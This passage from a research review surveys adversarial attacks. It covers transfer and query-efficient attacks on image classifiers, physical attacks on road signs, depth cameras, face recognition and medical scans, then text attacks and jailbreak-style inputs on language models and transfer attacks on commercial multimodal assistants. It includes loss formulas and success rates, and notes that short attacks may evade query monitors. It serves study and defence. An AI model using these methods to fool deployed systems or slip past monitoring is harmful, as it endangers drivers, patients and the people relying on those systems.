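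The benchmark also gives little support to one of Wang and colleagues' own conclusions. They advise against giving every surrogate equal weight and say that four more elaborate methods do better. Plain averaging scored 66.8%, and the four methods scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%, so only one did better, by 0.3 percentage points. Another method, MBA, scored 74.1% by sampling many variants of the surrogate instead of adjusting the weights of a few fixed networks.

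### Why targeted examples transfer less often

An untargeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes succeeds if the target model outputs any of the 999 wrong classes. If the surrogate classifies an altered image of a dog as a wolf and the target classifies it as a rug, the attack has still succeeded. A targeted attack meant to produce "piano" succeeds only if the target also outputs "piano". The change must therefore contain something that both networks associate with pianos, not just disrupt the features that identify a dog.

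The difference shows up when the same methods pursue both goals. Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks and only 10 for untargeted ones, but the targeted attacks still did worse:

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | Vision transformer, untargeted | Vision transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
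| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

All these examples were made on ResNet-50, and they can overfit to it severely. An attack called SU always made ResNet-50 give the answer the attacker wanted, but it succeeded on only 6.2% of pictures with VGG-16 and 0.9% with the vision transformer.

Attacks designed for targeted transfer often do better. Everywhere Attack works on many small regions of the picture at once, which helps because different networks rely on different parts. It reached 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on the vision transformer. Wang and colleagues call it the best attack of its type, but in their table it averages 41.3%, while L2T averages 56.6%. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks and learns which combination of transformations to use at each step.

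Defences stopped most targeted examples. Nearly every attack made the adversarially trained network give the attacker's chosen answer on less than 1% of pictures. OPS was the exception, at 45.2%, so the other attacks' low scores don't show that the network is safe from targeted transfer.

The same difficulty had appeared in the 2017 contest. The winning team saw no transfer from its targeted examples, so it attacked several commonly used networks directly. Its score of 40% was the best in the targeted track, but it gives little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar models.

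### Adding a few queries

A hybrid attack uses both surrogates and queries to the target. Suya and colleagues describe two main approaches: using surrogates to choose better queries, and using the target's outputs to improve the surrogates.

The simplest approach is to start a query attack from a transferred example, even if that example failed. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, examples made on an ensemble fooled the target on only 3.4% of ImageNet pictures, but a failed example can still be closer to success than the original photograph. A surrogate can also guide the search. The attack in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) estimates the target's gradient from queries, using the surrogate's gradient as a first guess. It calculates how much weight to give that guess, so a poor surrogate harms the estimate less.

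In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) used a simple search along the gradients of a surrogate model. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, their untargeted attack fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of pictures, with a median of six queries.

The other approach retrains the surrogate during the attack. After a query, the attacker can compare the actual change in the target's probability with the change the surrogate's gradient predicted, and adjust the surrogate to reduce the error. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) reports that this helps, but Cai, Song and colleagues call the improvement from such methods very slight in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022).

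Cai and colleagues left the surrogates unchanged and adjusted how much each one counted. Their attack, BASES, uses 20 networks and makes a picture x′ that minimises

w₁L₁(x′, t) + w₂L₂(x′, t) + … + w₂₀L₂₀(x′, t),

where t is the wanted class, Lᵢ is the loss of surrogate i, and the weights add up to 1. The attack starts with equal weights and sends the resulting picture to the target. If that fails, it makes two new pictures, one with a higher weight for a chosen surrogate and one with a lower weight. It queries the target with both, keeps the better weights and moves on to another surrogate. The search therefore involves only 20 numbers, although each picture has more than 100,000.

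They compared BASES with earlier hybrid attacks on 1,000 pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the success rates and average queries against VGG-19, with at most 500 queries per picture. GFCS is the attack by Lord and colleagues.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | Targeted success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 99.9% | 38 | 49.0% | 261 |
| GFCS | 100% | 14 | 89.1% | 101 |
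| TREMBA | 99.7% | 2.4 | 89.2% | 92 |
| BASES | 99.8% | 1.2 | 95.9% | 3.0 |

The targeted result is more impressive, since TREMBA already needed very few queries for untargeted attacks. In a test on 100 images, the first query, made with equal weights, got VGG-19 to give the target label 54% of the time. Adjusting the weights raised this to 96% within 50 queries. An attack this short might often finish before a query monitor such as Blacklight detected it.

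However, BASES had a considerable advantage because its surrogates included close relatives of all three main targets, such as VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19. It was less successful against a less familiar target in a label-only test. Cai and colleagues prepared a sequence of pictures using VGG-19 as a stand-in for the target, then tried them in order on six other networks. The attack fooled five of the six almost every time. The sixth was a large vision transformer, a type of network that accounted for only one of the 20 surrogates, and the success rate against it rose from 18% to 63% over the sequence.

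BASES also worked on Google Cloud Vision, whose models and training data Cai and colleagues didn't know. With a budget of 12/255, it changed the top label on 91 of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries. The test was untargeted, so any change of top label counted as a success, even one to a closely related description. The attack needed few queries but a lot of computation by the attacker, since making each picture with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

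More recent hybrids train a model in advance to propose changes. DifAttack, for example, learns from surrogates to separate the adversarial part of a picture from its visible content, then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial part. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many of these methods still need examples to transfer from the surrogates, or need extra training for each kind of attack.

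## Which vision tasks are affected, and do attacks work on physical objects?

Adversarial examples affect many vision tasks, including finding objects, judging distance, recognising faces and reading medical scans. For each of these tasks, some attacks have worked without access to the target model's parameters. Attacks also work on physical objects, but they usually need larger changes and succeed less often than attacks on digital images. The two best-known physical attacks, a 3D-printed turtle and a stop sign with stickers, relied on full access to the model.

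### Many answers for one picture

An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing it finds, and a segmentation network gives every pixel its own label, such as "dog" or "background". Both make many small classifications per picture, so an attacker has to change many answers at once. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, did this by adding up a loss over all of them. For a picture x and a change r, their white-box attack lowers

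Σₙ [ z(x + r, n, lₙ) − z(x + r, n, l′ₙ) ],

where n runs over the boxes or pixels, z is the network's raw score for a class, lₙ is the correct class and l′ₙ is a wrong class that the attack picks at random. If a pixel scores 8 for "dog" and 3 for "train", it adds 5 to the sum. Once "train" scores 6 and "dog" scores 4, the network has that pixel wrong, and the attack ignores it while it works on the others. Each round moves colour values by at most half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack needed about 30 to 55 rounds on average.

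Detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks, because a picture has far more possible boxes than pixels. The detectors in this test first proposed about 300 boxes and then classified each one. Changing the picture also changes the proposals, and the network may classify the new boxes correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the filter that removes overlapping boxes, which left about 3,000 to attack. Almost any new box was then close to one the attack had already covered.

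The table gives the standard accuracy score for each task. For segmentation, the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. For detection, it goes up when the model finds more of the objects and down when it reports objects that aren't there.

| Task and network | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures | Same changes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, FCN-Alex | 48.04% | 3.98% | 48.04% |
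| Segmentation, FCN-VGG | 65.49% | 4.09% | 65.47% |
| Detection, FR-ZF-07 | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| Detection, FR-VGG-07 | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |

For the last column, Xie and colleagues randomly rearranged the rows and columns of each change before adding it to the picture. The rearranged changes were just as large but had almost no effect. The original changes were typically less than one step per pixel, so rounding to whole numbers, as an ordinary image file requires, would probably have weakened them.

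Without the target's parameters, the attack was much weaker. Changes made on FR-ZF-07 cut the score of a detector with the same architecture but more training data from 61.07% to 22.15%, but they only lowered FR-VGG-07's score from 69.14% to 66.01%. Transfer between tasks worked better when the networks shared a design. Changes made on the segmentation network FCN-VGG lowered FR-VGG-07's score from 68.88% to 56.33% on another set of pictures. Summing the changes from four networks lowered the score of a detector not among the four from 80.20% to 64.52% on 110 pictures. Transfer methods for classifiers have improved a lot since 2017, so these figures may understate what an attacker could do now.

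An attacker can also try to make a network output a particular false scene. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes work by Metzen and colleagues, who changed images so that pedestrians disappeared from a network's map of a road scene. The same changes also worked on images the researchers hadn't used to create them.

### From a picture to an object

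An attacker who changes a physical object can't control the final pixels. The camera may be near or far, the light may change, and a printer may not reproduce the colours correctly. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures, photographed them with a phone and found that they still fooled a classifier. But the team took the photographs nearly straight on and used printed markers to crop and align them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes the dispute that followed, in which Lu and colleagues argued that such attacks wouldn't easily survive realistic changes of view.

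Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by building those changes into the attack. They used expectation over transformation, the averaging method that later helped to break randomised defences. For a wanted class t, it looks for an altered input x′ that maximises

average over v of [ log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ],

where v is a randomly chosen change of view, P is the model's probability for the wanted class, and d measures the visible difference between the altered and original versions. The constant λ sets how strongly the attack favours small differences.

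For a solid object, x is the texture (the colours on its surface), and v turns it into a picture of the object from one viewpoint. Each pixel is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so the attacker can calculate how changing the texture would change the model's answer. Each step averages over 40 views. Athalye and colleagues allowed for more variation in objects they planned to print: any rotation, light between half and double the normal level, camera noise, and errors of up to 30% in each printed colour.

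They tested the method on Inception-v3, using its parameters and choosing the wanted classes at random.

| What they altered | Views of each | Wanted class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, on a computer | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured 3D models, on a computer | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| One printed turtle, photographed | 100 | 82% ("rifle") | 2% |
| One printed baseball, photographed | 100 | 59% ("espresso") | 10% |

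The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. In many of the failures in the last two rows, it chose a label close to the attack's target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

3D models were harder to attack than flat pictures, even before any printing, because one texture has to work from every side. The average visible change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the 3D models. Printing may have lowered the success rate further, but two objects are too few to measure by how much. People also took the photographs while walking around the objects, rather than from a random sample of viewpoints.

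### Patches and road signs

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that can completely change one small area of a picture but leaves the rest alone. The attacker designs the patch to work on average across many scenes, positions, sizes and rotations, so they don't need to know where anyone will put it.

Researchers printed a patch designed to make classifiers output "toaster" and placed it on a table beside a banana. Without the patch, the classifier VGG-16 labeled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. A person would notice the patch but might take it for a decorative sticker. The test was white-box because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to design the patch.

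To test transfer, Brown and colleagues designed patches on four networks and pasted them digitally into photographs shown to a fifth. These patches worked better than a picture of a real toaster, but they had to be fairly large to fool an unfamiliar network reliably. The printed version did worse on a phone app they hadn't designed it for, working only when it filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't limited the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well, which may partly explain the weaker result.

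In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked road signs. Their method averages over real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles, and over artificial changes in brightness and position. A mask keeps the changes on the sign, and a penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce. They decided where to put stickers by first running the attack over the whole sign and looking for the areas where it made the most use of small changes.

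The researchers trained two traffic sign classifiers, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. The attacks used both models' parameters and aimed to make the models classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Camera standing still | Camera in a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with subtle changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | No result |
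| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The graffiti stickers failed in five of them, all at 10 feet or closer. In the driving tests, a phone filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour on a straight track, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame.

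These tests made the attack easier than it would be on a road, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the black and white stickers made the American classifier report the intended speed limit 70% of the time and the German one 60% of the time. The classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

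A real car also has to detect a sign before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu et al., 2017) found that these stickers didn't fool standard object detectors. Eykholt's group then developed an improved version that fooled the popular detector YOLO. They left open whether attacks would work without access to the model's parameters, and neither of their classifiers came from a commercial car.

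### Judging distance

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing pictures from two lenses a short way apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. If the lenses are B metres apart, the focal length is f pixels and the object shifts by s pixels, its distance is

Z = f · B / s.

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres. An object 10 metres away then shifts by 30 pixels between the two pictures. If the object has identical stripes 10 pixels apart, the software may match a stripe in one picture with the neighbouring stripe in the other. It would then measure a shift of 40 pixels and place the object at 7.5 metres, or measure a shift of 20 pixels and place it at 15 metres.

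*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September announcement from the University of Florida, reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough to cause this kind of error, and an ordinary fence can cause it without any attacker.

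The announcement gives no success rates or distances and doesn't specify how much the attacker needs to know. An attacker probably doesn't need a particular model's parameters, because the weakness comes from the matching process that these systems share. Rampazzi's team also developed defences, including a change to conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and avoids wrong matches. They tested their approach in simulation and on a real vehicle.

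*DepthVanish* (2025), an earlier paper on stereo cameras, reports that repeating an optimised texture misled depth models when inserted into digital images, but worked poorly as a printed patch. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats, which produced stripes, made the patch much more effective. The improved patch also fooled Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

Other attacks cover the whole vehicle with a texture instead of using a flat patch. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, 2025) used a texture that blends into the background in the estimated depth map. They also tested whether textures made on one stereo model fooled others. In a test with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, the attacked car kept its speed and lane and hit the vehicle in front. Zheng (*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, 2024) used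 a similar texture against single-camera systems, because flat patches work less well when the distance or angle changes.

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that scratches on a lens cover can alter depth estimates, including those from a commercial stereo camera. The scratches affect everything in the camera's view, but the attacker needs physical access to the camera.

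### Recognising faces

A face-recognition system usually turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts a match if two lists are similar enough. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, where an attacker tries to avoid recognition, from impersonation, where the attacker tries to pass as a particular person. Dodging resembles an untargeted attack because the attacker's face only has to stop matching their own record, while impersonation requires a match with someone else's record.

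The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces physical attacks on face recognition to Sharif and colleagues, who in 2016 printed adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames. The frames could help the wearer avoid recognition or impersonate someone else, but Sharif's group designed them for one wearer, facing the camera, with little change in distance or light. Later attacks used stickers, masks and bandages. The usual limit on the size of a perturbation doesn't apply to these attacks, since the attacker can change the covered area as much as they like.

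Fooling an unknown commercial system without querying it remains difficult, but some attacks have worked without access to the model's parameters. The survey describes physical tests in which 3D-printed face coverings got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) uses a few queries to design a patch. In most of its video frames, the wearer's face matched unrelated people more closely than it matched the wearer.

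Some physical attacks don't require printing. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) displays the patch on a smartphone screen, which avoids inaccurate printed colours. It reports better dodging results than earlier attacks against commercial services and a real camera. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a theatre trick in which a reflection seems to appear in mid-air. The reflection appears between the attacker's face and the camera, adding another person's features to the face. The attack fooled five open-source recognition models and also evaded software meant to detect fake or blended faces.

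### Reading medical images

Many medical images reach the classifier as digital files, so an attacker with access to the files doesn't have to deal with printing or changing viewpoints. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked the classifiers using 20 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.02, and separately using patches. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier, which had only two possible answers.

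| Pictures | Eye | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD with the target's parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD on a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch made with the target's parameters | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch made on a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The surrogates had the same architecture as the targets, so the attacker knew a lot about the targets even without their parameters. Finlayson and colleagues considered this realistic because most medical image classifiers started from one of a few public ImageNet networks. The patches transferred far better than PGD perturbations on skin images, though they were much easier to see.

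More recent white-box tests had similar results. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on five types of medical image. Average accuracy across classes fell to 0% for ordinary models but stayed between 57% and 74% for adversarially trained ones. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) attacked a network that looks for faint objects in test scans. A fast gradient attack made the network misclassify up to 75% of scans. A slower optimisation-based attack, which may have been poorly tuned, caused errors on about 50%.

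Evidence that attacks transfer between medical models is weaker than it looks from some recent figures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports average transfer rates of 52.8% to 95.4% for convolutional networks, depending on the dataset. But the study used networks trained on ImageNet without retraining them on medical images, so many of the wrong answers probably weren't caused by the attack.

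An attack can also produce a medically plausible image without keeping the pixel changes small. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to produce altered X-rays that change a classifier's answer. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a two-way test, but for only 73.8% in a test where the images could show several diseases. Some of the alterations in the second test may therefore have changed the correct answer as well as the classifier's.

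Finlayson and colleagues argued that fraud gives people a reason to attack medical systems. An insurer might require a classifier to confirm a diagnosis before paying for surgery, and a dishonest doctor could alter borderline images to get the diagnosis they wanted. Human reviewers would struggle to spot this, because specialists often disagree about borderline cases. Scanners could make later changes detectable by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image as they take it, but that wouldn't stop someone from putting an adversarial patch on the lens.

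## Are language models and multimodal assistants affected?

Language models and multimodal assistants are both vulnerable to adversarial examples. A few added or swapped words can make a language model misclassify a text, and a faint pattern on an image can make a commercial assistant describe something that isn't there. Text is hard to attack using gradients, even when the attacker has the model's parameters. Images are much easier to attack, and attacks on them often succeed against assistants whose parameters are secret.

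### Why gradients help less with text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, as with the colour values of a picture. The attacker can change a colour value slightly, such as from 120 to 121, but a slightly changed embedding no longer matches any token, so the attacker has to replace one token's embedding with another's.

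The gradient can still suggest which jumps to try. If a token has embedding e and a possible replacement has embedding e′, the estimated change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL,

which means multiplying the change in each number by its slope and adding up the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, a swap changed them by 0.4 and −0.6, and the slopes were 1.5 and −0.5. The estimated rise in the loss would be 0.6 + 0.3, or 0.9. A single gradient calculation gives such an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

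These estimates are rough because the slopes are accurate only near the original embedding, and the other tokens are some distance away. The attacker therefore runs the model on the most promising swaps and keeps the best one. Testing every combination is impossible, because ten added tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ of them.

Text attacks also have trouble keeping the correct answer the same. Raising every colour value in a photograph of a dog by one step still leaves a photograph of a dog, but deleting the single word "not" from "This film is not worth seeing" reverses the review. Counting changed words is therefore a poor substitute for the L∞ budget, and an attacker needs other grounds for believing that the correct answer is unchanged.

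### Early attacks on text

Robin Jia and Percy Liang (2017) avoided this problem by adding text instead of changing it. They tested reading-comprehension models, which answer questions about a paragraph, and added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. In one paragraph, John Elway was the quarterback who had played in a Super Bowl at 38. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in a "Champ Bowl", both fictional, and the model changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

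The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%, with partial credit given for answers that shared words with the correct one. When the attack could add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four of the models fell to 7%.

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published later that year, used the gradient estimate described above to choose single characters to change. In a news report about the centenary of Soweto, it changed "mood" to "mooP", where a reader would see only a typing mistake. This changed the classifier's label for the report from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

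TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues (2019), swaps words for synonyms and needs only the model's confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn to see which matter most to the correct answer, then tries replacing those first. It rejects a replacement if the part of speech changes or if a separate model rates the new sentence as too different in meaning. Against BERT, a leading language model at the time, it cut accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. Accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but this required changing 22% of the words.

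Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to judge text altered by TextFooler and a similar attack. Many of the word swaps had changed the meaning, and 38% had introduced grammatical errors. They then required closer similarity, until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a stricter grammar check. The attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

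Most of the measured success therefore depended on changes that a fair test would exclude. In image research, this problem arises mainly when large perturbations are allowed, but it affected the standard results for synonym-swap attacks.

### Do larger models resist better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how text classifiers' resistance to adversarial examples depends on their size. They used Pythia language models with 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six tasks included spotting spam, deciding whether a film review was positive, and deciding which of two words was longer.

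Their attacks only added tokens, usually at the end of the text. This could not change the right answer for two of the tasks, and the team checked a random sample by hand for the others. They also counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack.

The main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box method that adds ten tokens and improves them one swap at a time, using gradients to pick candidate replacements. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Model size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better on film reviews but not on spam.

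The effect of the attacker's computation was much more regular, with the success rate rising smoothly for every model as the attack ran longer. Larger models took more computation to attack in total, partly because each query to them takes more. A robustness figure for a language model therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of computation the attack used.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classifiers, where adversarial training clearly lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

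Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker black-box attack that builds its added text one token at a time, but their protection weakened when the attacker moved the added tokens away from the end of the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones lost more of it. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted reliably.

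Howe's team also compared how much attackers and defenders gain from more computation. On the spam task, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than twice as much computation as before. That favours the attacker at any fixed model size. But larger models took more computation to attack when the defender used the same amount, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters, and assumes that attackers don't find better methods than GCG.

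### When the model writes its own answer

It is often harder to tell whether an assistant's written answer is a failure than whether a spam filter has misclassified a message. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that work on adversarial attacks has become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to large language models. Researchers usually have another language model judge each answer, but that model makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly while missing the same failures as the judge.

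The attacks also have no natural limit on how much the input can change. Limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 makes sense for a photograph of a cat because the right answer depends on the photograph, and a picture of a dog would have a different right answer. But if developers want a model never to produce certain outputs, the attacker needn't stay close to any original text. Inputs that defeat a model's safety training are attacks of this kind, and Rando and colleagues say they still work against most models.

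They also report that gradient methods find stronger attacks on image classifiers than people can. For language models, however, people still find stronger attacks than automatic search does, even when the search uses the model's parameters. Gradients provide little guidance for text, and there is often no loss function that expresses what the attacker wants. The search has to optimise a crude substitute, while a person can use context and meaning directly.

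An attacker who has the parameters can also use these handmade attacks, so having resisted a white-box search is weak evidence that a language model is robust. Howe's experiments suggest that the unclear goal accounts for part of the difficulty. The attacks in those experiments had a precise goal, to produce a wrong label, and the gradient-based GCG was stronger than the black-box BEAST.

*Position* also presents counterarguments. One is that progress may be slower because researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one. Another is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando's team accepts that this may be true of typical attacks but sees little improvement in the worst case. Companies update their models without announcing it, so researchers often can't repeat a test on the same system. The paper recommends that scientific work focus on small, precisely defined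 problems. Howe's classification tests are a good example, although their results may not apply to models that write long answers.

### Matching the features of another picture

Attacks on pictures avoid most of these difficulties. A multimodal assistant contains a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers called features. The language model processes these features alongside the user's words. Colour values can change gradually, so attackers with an encoder can use the same gradient methods they would use against an image classifier.

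Companies keep their own encoders secret, but an attacker can use public ones as surrogates. One of the most common is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Many open multimodal models are built on CLIP or a similar encoder. Attacks on commercial assistants work best if the secret encoders and the surrogates respond to similar features.

The attacker starts with a source picture, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a harbour. The aim is to change the dog picture slightly so that the encoders produce features like those of the harbour. With five encoders, a simple version of the attack maximises

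cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(xₜ)) + … + cos(f₅(x + δ), f₅(xₜ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the source picture, xₜ is the target picture, δ is the change, and f₁ to f₅ are the encoders. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity carries over to the secret encoder, the assistant describes a harbour while a person still sees a dog. This is a targeted transfer attack in which the target is a picture instead of a class.

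Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) published a stronger version in October in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (multimodal large language models). They used InternVL3-1B (a small multimodal model), three versions of CLIP, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

Their attack matches the altered picture to the target in parts as well as as a whole. The encoders divide each picture into patches and produce features for every patch. The attack sorts these features into ten groups and pairs the groups in the altered picture with similar groups in the target. If a group has no good counterpart, the attack puts less weight on matching it, because a forced match might reflect a quirk of one encoder. It also averages gradients over five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour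 balance.

In a test on six commercial models with 100 pairs of pictures, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. The rate fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes and to 69.2% without the patch matching.

### Results on commercial assistants

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five recent commercial models on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with a budget of 16/255. They compared their attack with two earlier ones, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, which also combines several kinds of encoder. M-Attack-V2 comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), where LVLM stands for large vision-language model.

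| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The largest increase was on GPT-5.6-Luna, where the attack success rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. Testing this model only with the older attacks would have underestimated its vulnerability by more than half.

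These rates are far higher than most targeted transfer rates between ImageNet classifiers. OPS, for example, reached only 13.0% on a vision transformer. The rates may be higher because the assistants' encoders resemble the public ones and the attackers used five surrogates instead of one. Success is also defined more loosely, since the assistant's description only has to resemble the target picture, not match one of 1,000 fixed labels.

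### What counts as a success

Each assistant described both the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a success. Chance resemblance explains almost none of these successes, because the weakest attack in the main test on six slightly older commercial models had an average success rate of only 0.1% under the same rule.

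The rule counts only mistakes that lead towards the target. If the altered dog picture made an assistant describe a crumpled blanket, the attack would count as a failure even though the assistant was wrong, so the figures may understate how often the assistants make mistakes. But a description can also score 0.5 by getting the main subject of the target right and the rest wrong. The tests also covered only general descriptions, so they don't show how often an assistant would wrongly answer a specific question, such as what colour the dog's collar is.

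The choice of 0.5 as the cutoff makes a large difference to the success rate. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), another October study, counted scores of 0.3 or more as successes but also reported results for stricter cutoffs. The table shows the success rates for the version of the attack that queries the target model.

| Score needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
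|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Three people also judged 300 of the assistants' answers without seeing GPT-4o's decisions. By majority vote, 77.7% matched the target picture, compared with 79.3% according to GPT-4o at a limit of 0.3. The individual decisions agreed in 93.7% of cases. This is good evidence that a limit of 0.3 is reasonable for that test. It also suggests that the limit of 0.5 used by Jia's team may be stricter than human judgment, although the two studies asked for descriptions of different lengths.

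### M-Attack-V2 and GPT-6

Zhao and colleagues designed M-Attack-V2 to fix a fault in their earlier attack, M-Attack, which repeatedly cropped the source and target pictures at random and matched the crops. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each of a vision transformer's patches, so even heavily overlapping crops produced gradients in almost unrelated directions. As a result, successive steps did little to reinforce one another.

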